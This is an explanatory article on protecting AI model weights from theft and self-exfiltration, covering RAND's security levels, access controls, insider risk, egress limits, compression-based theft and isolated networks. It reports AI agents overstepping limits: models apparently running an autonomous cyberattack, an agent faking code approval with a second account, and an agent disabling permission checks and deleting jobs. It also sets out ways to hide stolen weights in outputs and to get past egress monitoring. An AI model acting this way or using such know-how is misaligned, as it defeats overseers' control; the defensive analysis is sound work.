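# Protecting AI model weights: hardware security, access control and the prevention of theft and self-exfiltration

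## What model weights are, who might take them, and the five security levels

Model weights are the numbers that a machine-learning model learns in training and then uses to turn an input into an output. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, can have trillions of them. They are the product of most of the developer's spending on computing and data. Anyone with the weights, ordinary software and enough computers can run the model. The developer can't monitor a copy run elsewhere or cut off its user, because those controls are not part of the weights. Weight security means keeping the weights secret while the developer's own machines constantly read them to answer requests.

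### The file and its copies

The size of the file is the number of weights, also called parameters, multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. One trillion parameters take up about one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each. The model card in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters for the Chinese company's freely downloadable model of that name. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per parameter, because Moonshot distributes the weights in a compressed format.

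The research organisation RAND gave two reasons for focusing its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, on the weights. First, the file's size makes it easier to protect, because moving terabytes takes time and somebody may notice. A model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, is harder to protect because an engineer can memorise it and many more people need to know it. Second, the weights are valuable. Reproducing them legitimately takes computing power, data and training methods, and training alone cost a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only the architecture, which the file's structure may reveal, and computers to run the model. RAND estimated the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being roughly three quarters of a word.

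There is usually more than one copy of a model's weights. RAND lists five environments in which weights need protection: training, research on the trained model, the company's internal use, the public interface through which customers send requests, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. The weights are held on storage systems, training clusters and the inference servers that run the finished model, often in a cloud company's data centre. There are also unplanned copies, such as snapshots left over from training, backups and researchers' temporary duplicates. A thief who finds one of these doesn't need to attack the well-guarded original.

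Theft of weights is also permanent. A company can't switch off a stolen model the way it can change a stolen password, and copying leaves no trace that would show how many copies exist. RAND found at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked and could not be recovered. It cites Meta's language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

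### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with a secret number, the key, can read it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies at home and abroad, recommends encrypting data at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, and in use by a processor. Data in use is the hardest to protect because an ordinary chip must decrypt numbers before it can multiply them. Weights that are in use all day are therefore readable in a machine's memory all day, unless the machine has special hardware for confidential computing, which runs programs inside a protected part of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot read.

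Encryption also makes the key a target. The standard that the agencies recommend, AES-256, uses a 32-byte key. An attacker who could never smuggle out two terabytes unnoticed may be able to steal the key and then copy the encrypted file from a less guarded place. RAND points out that side channels, which are unintended signals such as power use or timing that reveal what a chip is computing, can leak a model's key even though they are too slow to leak the whole model.

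Hash functions and digital signatures help detect tampering with a file but do not keep it secret. A hash function turns a file into a short digest that changes if any part of the file changes, so a recipient can recompute the digest and compare. However, an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the published digest. A digital signature addresses this problem. As NIST, the US standards institute, describes, the signer feeds the digest into an algorithm along with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance of who signed the information and that nobody has modified it since.

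### Four ways to lose a model

The first danger is that criminals, competitors or foreign intelligence services will steal the weights by breaking into the developer's systems or those of a supplier. In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. Protecting the weights is much harder for a company whose own government is willing to use state power against it.

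Theft by insiders calls for different defences, because an insider starts with legitimate access. Encrypted disks do not stop an employee whose job includes decrypting them. The employee does not have to be disloyal, either. RAND points out that a recruiter need not reveal who they work for and can fit the story to the target, for example by telling someone who thinks AI is moving too fast that handing over a file will slow it down. Requiring a second person to approve each sensitive action is meant to prevent this kind of theft.

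A third party can also copy a model through its public interface, without access to the weight file. The copier sends many queries and uses the answers either to work out some of the weights (extraction) or to train a new model (distillation). According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the three US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Securing the weight file does not prevent this kind of copying, because the copier uses the same interface as every customer.

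The last route is self-exfiltration, in which the model copies its own weights out of its developer's control. None of RAND's 2024 attack vectors involves the model itself taking the weights, and the idea seemed more remote then than it does now. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #78* that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced in July 2026 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and that OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried it out. Self-exfiltration differs from breaking into another company because it would also require the model to reach the weights file, move it and find somewhere to run it. But a model that can break into another company has some of the skills it would need, and it already works inside its developer's network.

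### RAND's map of attacks

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials and fourteen senior staff of leading AI companies. It used the interviews and published sources to identify 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. RAND included a method if it found a successful real-world use, if most experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that never became public. Most of the cases below involve other kinds of secret, because there are still few publicly known thefts of AI models but many of other valuable files.

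| Category | Vectors | A case that RAND cites |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The LastPass breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer; a fix had existed for over two years |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | An attacker entered Uber in 2022 by tricking staff, and got past its second login check the same way |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | The SolarWinds attackers forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud |
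| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023 through an access token with too broad a scope |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Researchers recovered one layer of several OpenAI models through ordinary paid access |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Over 15 years, 17 families of malware used USB devices to reach computers with no network connection |
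| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Attackers posing as night cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Thieves reached the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | US authorities arrested two Navy sailors in 2023 for passing military information to China for bribes |

RAND concludes from the spread that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a cleaner, or someone posing as one, can still steal the weights from a developer with flawless software.

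The experts then scored each method's feasibility, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for five classes of attacker. They judged that eight methods were probably beyond the three weaker classes but within reach of the top two. A company that has only defended itself against criminals is likely to overlook these methods.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND groups attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and pairs each with a security level (SL1 to SL5). A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints both sets of definitions in full.

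| Pair | Size of the operation | Typical attackers | What the level should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | Likely, amateur attempts |
| OC2 / SL2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professionals; skilled groups making a low-priority attempt | Likely, most opportunistic professional efforts |
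| OC3 / SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with good access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Likely, syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 / SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | Likely, most of their standard operations |
| OC5 / SL5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | Plausibly, most of those operations |

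Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND assigned each measure to the lowest level whose matching attacker had a realistic chance (a score above 1) of carrying out the attack it guards against, then adjusted the lists with the experts over several rounds. SL1 is roughly what a company gets from modern cloud services and sensible settings. SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, and limits how many places hold a copy. It does not cover insider threats, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, a developer lets fewer people access the weights and requires them to use software that makes the weights hard to copy.

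At SL4, hardware replaces software in enforcing limits at the critical points, because software may contain zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them. RAND observes that defending against an attacker with two zero-days differs from defending against one with fifty, who can break through several software defences in turn. The number of independent layers therefore rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL5 also moves all weights, except those serving customers, onto a completely isolated network. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

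All of this is expert judgement, and nobody has tested it by attacking a sample of SL3 and SL4 systems and counting the break-ins. The feasibility scores are rounded summaries of opinion, in RAND's words a "center of mass". Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 defences. If one operation has a 5 per cent chance of success, twenty independent attempts have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). RAND believes that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so a system that will "likely" stop any one of them could still lose its weights within the year if enough of them had the same target.

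The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether the number of people with access must fall to the low tens. RAND suspects that its assessment is too optimistic, because government interviewees said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. The levels help companies find what they have overlooked and give companies and officials a shared vocabulary for describing attackers, but they do not give the probability of theft.

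### How much theft would matter

One reason to treat theft as grave is that it removes the developer's safeguards. A developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts only while the model runs on machines it controls. Once the model runs on a thief's machines, the developer can no longer monitor it, and further training can remove any refusals the model has learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a frontier model's weights also give whoever obtains them a working capability straight away, without doing any research. A thief can also publish the weights, which allows people who lacked the skill to steal them to misuse the model.

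One objection is that open-weight models, which anyone may download, trail the best closed ones by only some months, and their developers cannot monitor them either. On this view, a theft matters only to the extent that the stolen model is better than the best free one, and that gap shrinks as free models catch up. A second objection is that a thief also needs hardware and expertise to run the weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for running Kimi K3, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*.

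The objection about hardware is the weaker of the two. The need for hardware rules out hobbyists, who couldn't get through SL3 defences anyway, but the states that could steal a well-guarded model have chips and engineers, and a criminal group can try to rent them. The objection about timing is strong for an ordinary model but much weaker for the first model to gain a dangerous ability, such as finding software flaws, because defenders may need those few months to make repairs. The timing objection also treats the gap between leaders and followers as fixed. If some followers keep up by distilling the leaders' models, as the September warning suggests, the gap depends partly on how well developers guard their interfaces. RAND does not say which models need which security level. It excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure, and notes that guarding particular copies is pointless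 once a developer has released a model publicly.

### Why know-how is harder to guard

Knowledge of how to build a model also remains useful for later models, even after a stolen model is out of date. On 20 July 2026 RAND extended its framework to cover what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such insights halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen the idea before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards, though they would still have needed the chips, data and engineers to train one.

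The extension keeps the nine categories and the five attacker classes. Drawing on 20 experts, it identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels. These levels build on the earlier ones, so a developer protecting an insight must first protect the weights of the models that use it. Those weights can reveal some of the methods behind the models. Six of the vectors are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, coaxing information out of a researcher in conversation, and hiring or befriending former employees.

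A technical insight may be a few lines of code or a few sentences, so there is no large transfer to detect, as there would be with a terabyte of weights. Workshop participants said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A developer also can't confine know-how to a few servers, as SL2 does with weights, because it is also in documents, chat messages, laptops and the memories of people who may change jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose compartmentalisation, which means splitting up the knowledge so that few people hold all of it.

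That slows research in a field where people make progress by combining one another's ideas. At the two highest insight levels, the measures include travel restrictions, a ban on working from home and living quarters on site. The experts who favoured such measures did not deny the drawbacks, and those who objected to the drawbacks mostly accepted that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether any given secret justified the measures.

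## Controlling which people and programs can reach the weights

A weights file sits on particular machines, so its owner can control who can reach it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publicly lists ten controls for protecting weights in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). The August edition lists the same ten, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

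### One request, check by check

Suppose an engineer needs to open the weights file to find out why a server is producing garbled answers. When the engineer signs in, the system looks up the permissions for that job. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes giving each role only the access it needs, so a thief who takes over a salesperson's account can't request the weights. Systems holding weights also accept sign-ins only from laptops that the company manages and has approved, so someone who has bought the engineer's password can't use it to sign in from their own computer.

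Next the engineer touches a hardware security key, a small device that signs a challenge from the website. The signature is tied to the site's address, so the real site will reject a signature collected by a fake login page. A code sent by text message lacks this protection, because the victim may type it into the fake page and the attacker can then enter it on the real site.

An attacker can also skip the login by stealing a token, the piece of data that keeps a user signed in. Anthropic's systems therefore block sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, which is meant to make a stolen token useless on the thief's own machines. Users of privileged cloud accounts must also sign in again every hour. These measures don't stop an attacker who controls an engineer's laptop, because the requests then come from the engineer's own device, in an approved location, during a genuine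 session.

Two-party authorisation is meant to stop both dishonest engineers and outside attackers who have compromised an engineer. An engineer requesting access to the weights must give a reason, and a second person must approve the request when it is made. The permission expires automatically after a limited time. To get the weights this way, an outside attacker has to compromise or deceive two people.

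Allowlisting makes a laptop harder to take over by letting it run only programs on an approved list. Traditional antivirus software instead blocks programs it recognises as harmful, so it can miss new ones. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting and its detection software together block "less sophisticated malware". A capable attacker can look for a flaw in an approved program.

Finally, a central log records activity, and software searches it for unusual patterns. This can't stop a theft, but it can alert the security team while the theft is under way. The October 2024 plans on Anthropic's (2026) policy page include fake model weights as decoys. No employee has a reason to open them, so an attempt to do so is a strong sign of an intruder.

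The other three controls on the list limit what an intruder can do after getting in. They divide the network into separate zones, prevent anyone from saving weights to storage outside the company's control, and cap the rate of outbound traffic.

The list gives the purpose of each control but not how often it works. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in the August edition without identifying the six, as ai.rud.is points out. Secrecy about weak points is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from telling whether a control such as two-party authorisation has exceptions. It may well have some, since in 2025 Anthropic named "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do.

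### Why the number of accounts matters

An account has standing access if it can reach a system at any time without a fresh request. Each such account is another one a thief could compromise. Suppose each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 1,000 accounts is compromised that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. With 50 accounts, it is 4.9 per cent.

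| Accounts with access | One compromised account is enough | Two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |

The right-hand column also subtracts the chance that exactly one account is compromised, which for 50 accounts is 50 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. Two-party authorisation helps much more when few people have access. With 1,000 accounts, an attacker still has a one-in-four chance of compromising at least two.

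This calculation assumes that accounts are compromised independently, but they usually share an identity service that issues logins, management software that can install programs on every laptop, and administrators who can replace a lost key. An attacker who takes over one of these may be able to act as both requester and approver. If a shared tool has a 1 per cent chance of compromise, the total risk for 50 accounts with two-party authorisation rises from 0.12 to about 1.1 per cent, nearly all of it from the tool. Cutting the number of accounts from 50 to 20 would then hardly reduce the risk. The SolarWinds attackers, who forged login tokens, exploited a weakness of this kind.

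Anthropic worked on both problems in spring 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. The company also retired some shared internal services and required the remaining ones to verify each other's identity before communicating. The paper doesn't give the number of accounts before or after, so outsiders can't do the calculation above for Anthropic.

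For this work, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting set criteria, and most had met them by early summer. The company said its exposure "was growing faster than our defenses", partly because its newest model was good enough to attract well-resourced thieves.

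### Insiders

An employee with permission to read the weights has already passed most of the checks. Developers can screen people before giving them access, but because thieves are rare, most of the people flagged are likely to be honest. Suppose that one of 1,000 employees is a thief, and that a screening method catches 90 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest people. It will flag about 50 honest employees and probably the thief. Those 50 people may lose access or a job they deserved. Screening at hiring also can't identify someone whom a foreign agency recruits two years later.

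Separation of duties splits a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone, so it works without anyone having to guess who is dishonest. Two-party authorisation is one example, but it fails if the engineer who wants the weights can also rewrite the approval software. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews for some changes to code that handles weights or security. It also requires signed changes and a designated team to own the critical parts.

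These rules slow research, because people have to wait for approvals and can't freely inspect the systems they work on. To limit this, Anthropic's published 2024 plans include tools that let researchers work without handling the weights directly. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine code changes, and says the review rules have not significantly slowed engineering, though it gives no measurement. The plans also include a programme that rewards employees for reporting insider risks, which may catch a thief but also encourages colleagues to watch one another.

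Even with these measures, Anthropic doesn't promise to stop everyone who has access. Its main weight protections belong to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covers. An insider counts as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Insiders without such access are basic. The engineer with the garbled server is therefore sophisticated. RAND's similarly named SL3 is not equivalent, because it should probably stop an insider with good access.

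Before 14 May 2025, according to Anthropic, its policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company widened the exclusion that month, when it also activated ASL-3. In February 2026, it explained that stopping such insiders, or states with new attack methods, would take more investment in security than it had made. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic added in August that no frontier developer meets that standard.

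That argument is about feasibility and doesn't make the danger any smaller. Anthropic's 2025 policy left out targeted state attacks for a different reason, that the model should not add much to what those attackers could already do. The same can't be assumed when an employee sells or publishes the weights, because whoever gets them next may gain a great deal.

### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

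Claude also runs on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop their own AI models. Anthropic's policy commits it to protecting the weights against corporate espionage teams. An online essay, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that running Claude on these services breaks that commitment, because those teams include any at the three cloud companies, whose staff control the machines on which the weights are in use.

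One reply from Anthropic staff was that the May 2025 change had put this threat out of scope, because it excluded sophisticated insiders. In the other, an employee said that a cloud company's employees remain in scope if they can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to weights, and that Anthropic is probably well protected against them. He added that the judgement was not his to make, and that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident.

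The replies are compatible if very few people at the cloud companies have authorised access, which the critic doubted. If senior executives count as having access because they run the infrastructure, the policy excludes the people with the strongest commercial motive to take the weights. The critic first estimated that hundreds of people had both motive and opportunity, then allowed that the number might be in the tens.

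So the dispute depends on a number that outsiders don't have. Anthropic requires its partners to maintain equivalent controls, including role-based access, audit logs, insider-threat protections and approval for access to model deployments. These requirements should stop an ordinary technician acting alone, but they are weaker against a cloud company whose management wants the weights, because that company operates the controls. The critic is right that readers of the phrase "corporate espionage teams" would not expect this exception.

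### The contractors who got a key

A case from April 2026 shows how people can use a model without permission even if they can't reach its weights. After an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a secret string that lets a program send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

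Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no model weights or customer data and did not breach the company's core networks. Anthropic could end their use of the model by disabling the key.

Press reports that month described outsiders reaching the same model through a contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that members of an online forum used the credentials of a member who worked for a company evaluating Anthropic's models, and found Mythos using details from a data breach at the recruiting startup Mercor. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, quotes a spokesperson confirming an investigation into a vendor's environment. The two reports may describe the same incident, but they differ on how the group got in.

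The incident offers evidence that contractors were a weak point. Roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, and outside vendors had vetted them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic itself concluded that, before April 2026, someone planning harm could probably have got a job at one of those vendors. A security expert told Fortune (2026) that if a random forum could get access, China must already have done so, but this is a guess, and the incident offers no evidence for it.

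### AI agents as privileged accounts

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands and using other software. When an employee starts an agent under their own account, it can usually read whatever the employee can read. The earlier checks establish that the right person has signed in on the right laptop, but the agent starts work after those checks and may misunderstand its task or follow malicious instructions hidden in a document it reads. An agent with a privileged employee's permissions is therefore itself a privileged account. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the "blocking interventions" for the company's own models.

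Human approval of each command gives less protection than it seems to. Anthropic found in February that employees reviewing its coding agent's commands did poorly against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Almost every command is harmless, so people stop looking carefully. Most users also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking. The company also reported that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely used login credentials in ways the user had not intended.

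ai.rud.is describes a case from the August report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs. Nobody was monitoring them, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass.

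A developer can limit the damage an agent can do by giving each agent a separate account with only the permissions its task requires. Separate accounts also let the log distinguish an agent's actions from an employee's. But if the agents run on the same model, a malicious instruction that works on one may work on all of them, including an agent that reviews the others' requests.

An agent may also control more than one account. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave agents internet access in a July 2026 exercise. One agent hid malware in a bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to fake an approval. A hardware key that a person must touch would make it harder to fake approvals this way.

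## Limiting how much data can leave the network

An intruder who gets past every access check still has to move the weights off the developer's network. An egress limit (a cap on how much data may leave a network in a given time) slows this step. Ten pages of text take about 30 kilobytes, so a cap high enough for the model's answers to customers can still be too low for someone to steal terabytes of weights quickly. The cap slows all intruders equally, whether they used a stolen password or an unknown software flaw.

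The shortest time in which a thief can send the file is:

time = file size in bits ÷ (compression factor × permitted rate)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds.

| Permitted rate | One terabyte | After fourfold compression |
|---|---|---|
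| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

A cap on outbound bandwidth has to cover all routes out of the network combined, because ten connections at 10 megabits per second each carry 100 megabits per second in total. The machine that enforces the cap also has to be protected, since an intruder who takes it over can raise the cap. A cap does little to protect small files. At 10 megabits per second, sending out an encryption key takes far less than a second, and sending out a 100-megabyte adapter (a set of extra weights that specialises a model for one job) takes 80 seconds.

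### From a blog post to a working control

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) makes the argument for upload limits that later papers cite, although Greenblatt expected that the basic idea was already well known. In his strictest version, the developer keeps the total data leaving its inference servers below the size of the weights, so even a thief in full control of those servers couldn't send out a complete copy. Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, gave a 25 per cent chance that this could work fairly cheaply against everyone except thieves who get physical access, for example to carry out a drive. He gave a 60 per cent chance that limiting uploads and compressing outputs would at least be a useful line of defence.

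The proposal doesn't stop an intruder from running the model unmonitored on the developer's own machines. Greenblatt thought this much less bad than theft, and the developer can at least stop it once they find out.

Anthropic introduced "preliminary" egress limits in May 2025 and called them more experimental than its other new controls. To set a cap, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it detect attacks. It expected to lower the caps over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed only that the limits made stealing its "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It has not published the rates it allows, so outsiders cannot tell whether a theft would take hours or months.

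During its security work in spring 2026, Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. A program on such a cluster can't contact an outside address unless someone has approved the route. This complements a rate cap because it leaves fewer routes for a thief to use and for the developer to measure and limit.

### How far a thief can shrink the file

The thief chooses the compression factor, so a developer can't rely on it being low. Developers often compress models two- to fourfold to make them cheaper to run. They rarely go much further, because a chip reads the weights again for every token it produces, so the weights must be in a form it can use quickly. A thief can compress them more, because they only have to expand the file once, on their own machines after the transfer, and can then repair the damage from compression with further training.

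In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much this freedom helps. They divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of typical groups. They then repeated the process up to four times on the remaining error. After decompressing the weights, they trained the model further on ordinary text.

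The experiments used two versions of Qwen2, an openly available Chinese model. One measure of the results was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. The size reductions below are relative to storing each weight in 16 bits.

| Model | Bits per weight | Size reduction | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 (original) | none | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
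| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| 7 billion weights | 16 (original) | none | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, while a leading conventional method reduced its score to chance. The repair training used a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the original training data. Random weights given the same training scored no better than chance, so the ability must have come from the compressed file.

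The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. This does not fit the paper's summary that 16- to 100-fold compression has "minimal trade-offs". The larger model had only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain part of the loss. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to compress, and that a 70-billion-weight Llama model might shrink 160-fold. But they base this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, and did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions.

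These factors also don't apply to a file that is already compressed. Moonshot distributes Kimi K3 at about 4.5 bits per weight, so compressing it to 1.15 bits would make the file only about four times smaller.

### What compression does to the odds

Brown and colleagues also modelled the theft of a GPT-4-sized model, with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each. The thief controls the server, but the developer inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the data in ordinary answers. Up to 200,000 fake accounts collect these answers, and a tenth of the bits in each answer carry stolen data. The permitted rate in the formula is then the number of bits sent to each user per day, times the number of accounts, times one tenth. The results depend heavily on the type of output the service provides.

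| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Sending images and voice as well as text speeds up theft of the weights about a thousandfold, far more than compression does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the language model's servers from the systems that produce images and voice, so that only text has to cross the capped connection.

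Shortening the transfer helps the thief only if someone might have noticed the longer one. The model assumes a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day. At that rate, the 118-day theft succeeds 89 per cent of the time (0.999¹¹⁸), and compression raises this to 99.6 per cent. If the daily chance of detection were 5 per cent, compression would raise the thief's chance of success from 0.2 to 83 per cent. A developer that uses an egress limit to slow a theft therefore also has to spend money on detecting it. The model omits one factor in the developer's favour: compressing terabytes on a hacked server takes computing power and may attract attention.

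### Changing the weights to hinder a thief

Compression relies on patterns, so Brown and colleagues retrained a small model to make its rows of weights less alike. The retrained model was only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress, which would lengthen a ten-day theft to eleven days at most.

Brown and colleagues also examined a moving-target defence that Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, proposed in 2023. The server transforms the weights at regular intervals so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. It can do this without changing the model's output because some parts of a language model depend only on the product of two tables of numbers. Doubling one table and halving the other leaves the product unchanged, and the defence does something similar with rotations. However, a thief can realign the pieces using a standard calculation called singular value decomposition.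 The thief must then turn them into working weights. Brown and colleagues did this for one layer in tens of training steps, but found it much harder for all the layers at once.

The researchers favour a forensic watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without error after training the model on a further 1.2 million tokens. However, they used far more tokens, a billion, to repair a compressed model, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. A watermark can't prevent theft, but it may help a developer recognise its model afterwards and work out which data centre it was stolen from.

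### Working on an isolated network

A developer can go further and disconnect the machines that hold the weights from the outside world, but people still need to send in code and data and get results out.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, describes how this could work. Researchers would work on a network with no external connections, in specially secured offices and data centres. Separate "weight enclaves" within this network would hold the machines that read the weights, including those for training and inference. Code could enter an enclave only after being tested and signed. Data from outside would wait in a staging area for automated checks and human review.

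Hardware would cap the speed of the connection that carries results out of the enclave. To use less of that capacity, the developer could remove the model's private reasoning from its answers or send out only summaries. A powerful model could also write a plan for an experiment that less capable models outside the enclave would carry out. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a cap, because it depends on the size of the model and how long the developer wants a theft to take.

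Anthropic set out to test a small version of such a network in 2026. According to its *Previous goals*, the project would simulate isolated networks, "green lines" for limited remote connections, and physical security, partly to learn how much they would slow its staff. On 5 May, the company postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September to concentrate on its wider security work. It also said initial discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI may exist. Anthropic did not elaborate, but one plausible reason is construction time, since Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers must plan secure buildings and specialised hardware years ahead.

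By 19 October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test how much productivity it would lose. It had looked at the systems that would take longest to change, listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production. It had mostly left physical security aside. It planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It published no figure for lost productivity and did not say whether the work had settled its doubts.

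This plan is less ambitious than isolating all of its research. An inference server does one predictable job, whereas researchers keep bringing in new software and data and need to see the results.

### Moving bulk data by hand

Some legitimate transfers involve as much data as a theft of the weights would. Under the draft standard, each weight enclave must be in a single facility and can't have a direct network connection to another enclave. If a transfer would exceed the outbound limit, staff must carry the data under guard on encrypted physical media, such as drives.

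The rule could severely hamper a developer that trains one model at several sites. During training, each site calculates a correction for every weight, and the sites regularly combine their corrections so that they keep working on the same model. For a model with a trillion weights, a full set of corrections at two bytes each is two terabytes, which would take 18.5 days to send at 10 megabits per second. Driving the data to the other site might take a day, but developers usually want to combine corrections far more often than that.

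Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule. They speculatively suggest that sites training a model by trial and error could instead exchange their corrections on drives once a day. A fast encrypted link between sites would avoid the problem, but they are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in series. They leave the question open and invite other solutions.

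### When customers' answers rival the weights

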